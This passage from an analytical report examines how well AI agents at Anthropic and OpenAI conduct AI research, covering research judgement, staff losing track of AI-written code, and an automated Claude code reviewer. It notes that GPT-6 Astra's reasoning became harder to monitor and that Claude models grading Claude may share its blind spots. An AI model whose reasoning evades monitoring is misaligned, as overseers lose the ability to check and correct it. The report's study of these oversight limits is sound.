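Outside evidence on judgement is less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents were given unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit what the companies report. OpenAI reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's agents did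 far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The July and September results predate the strongest models METR studied, so they may understate what the newest models can do. But they suggest that models have improved faster at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion about its own models and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can close the gap.

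### People's understanding and the AI's own

People are losing track of some of this work. In a comment Anthropic published, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff also generate far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor.

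None of this shows that the AI understands itself less well. A model whose reasoning people cannot follow might still predict accurately what a change to its training will do, and a model can write clear reasoning yet predict poorly. Staff confusion affects foresight only while people help design the AI. For now, people choose the research directions and approve the changes, so their difficulty keeping up slows the whole effort. If AI took over those jobs, human confusion would no longer slow anything, but the company would lose a check that doesn't share the AI's blind spots.

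Code that people can't understand may also be a problem for the AI, because an agent often has to extend code that it doesn't remember writing. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. In *SlopCodeBench*, however, Anthropic's successive models wrote code that was no easier to extend. Both could be right, because the staff judge code that people have directed and reviewed, while agents in the benchmark work without human help.

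Anthropic has one data series whose tasks come from a real, growing codebase. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Engineers were adding code faster than ever during that period, so this is some evidence that Claude's grasp of the system kept up with its size. But the mix of tasks changed, and Claude can test its work as it goes. A session also counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, so side effects that appear weeks later aren't counted. A Claude model judges the sessions, and it may share the blind spots of the model it judges. The same is true of the next-step test and the ratings for the index of Claude-led research.

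Anthropic's test of its automated code reviewer comes closest to measuring foresight about side effects. A Claude model now checks each proposed change to the company's code for defects before the change takes effect. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is a gain in foresight for the organisation. The figure doesn't include the false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and it covers ordinary software, where the effects of a change are easier to trace than in a trained network. It also comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the share Claude catches is rising faster than the number of side effects.
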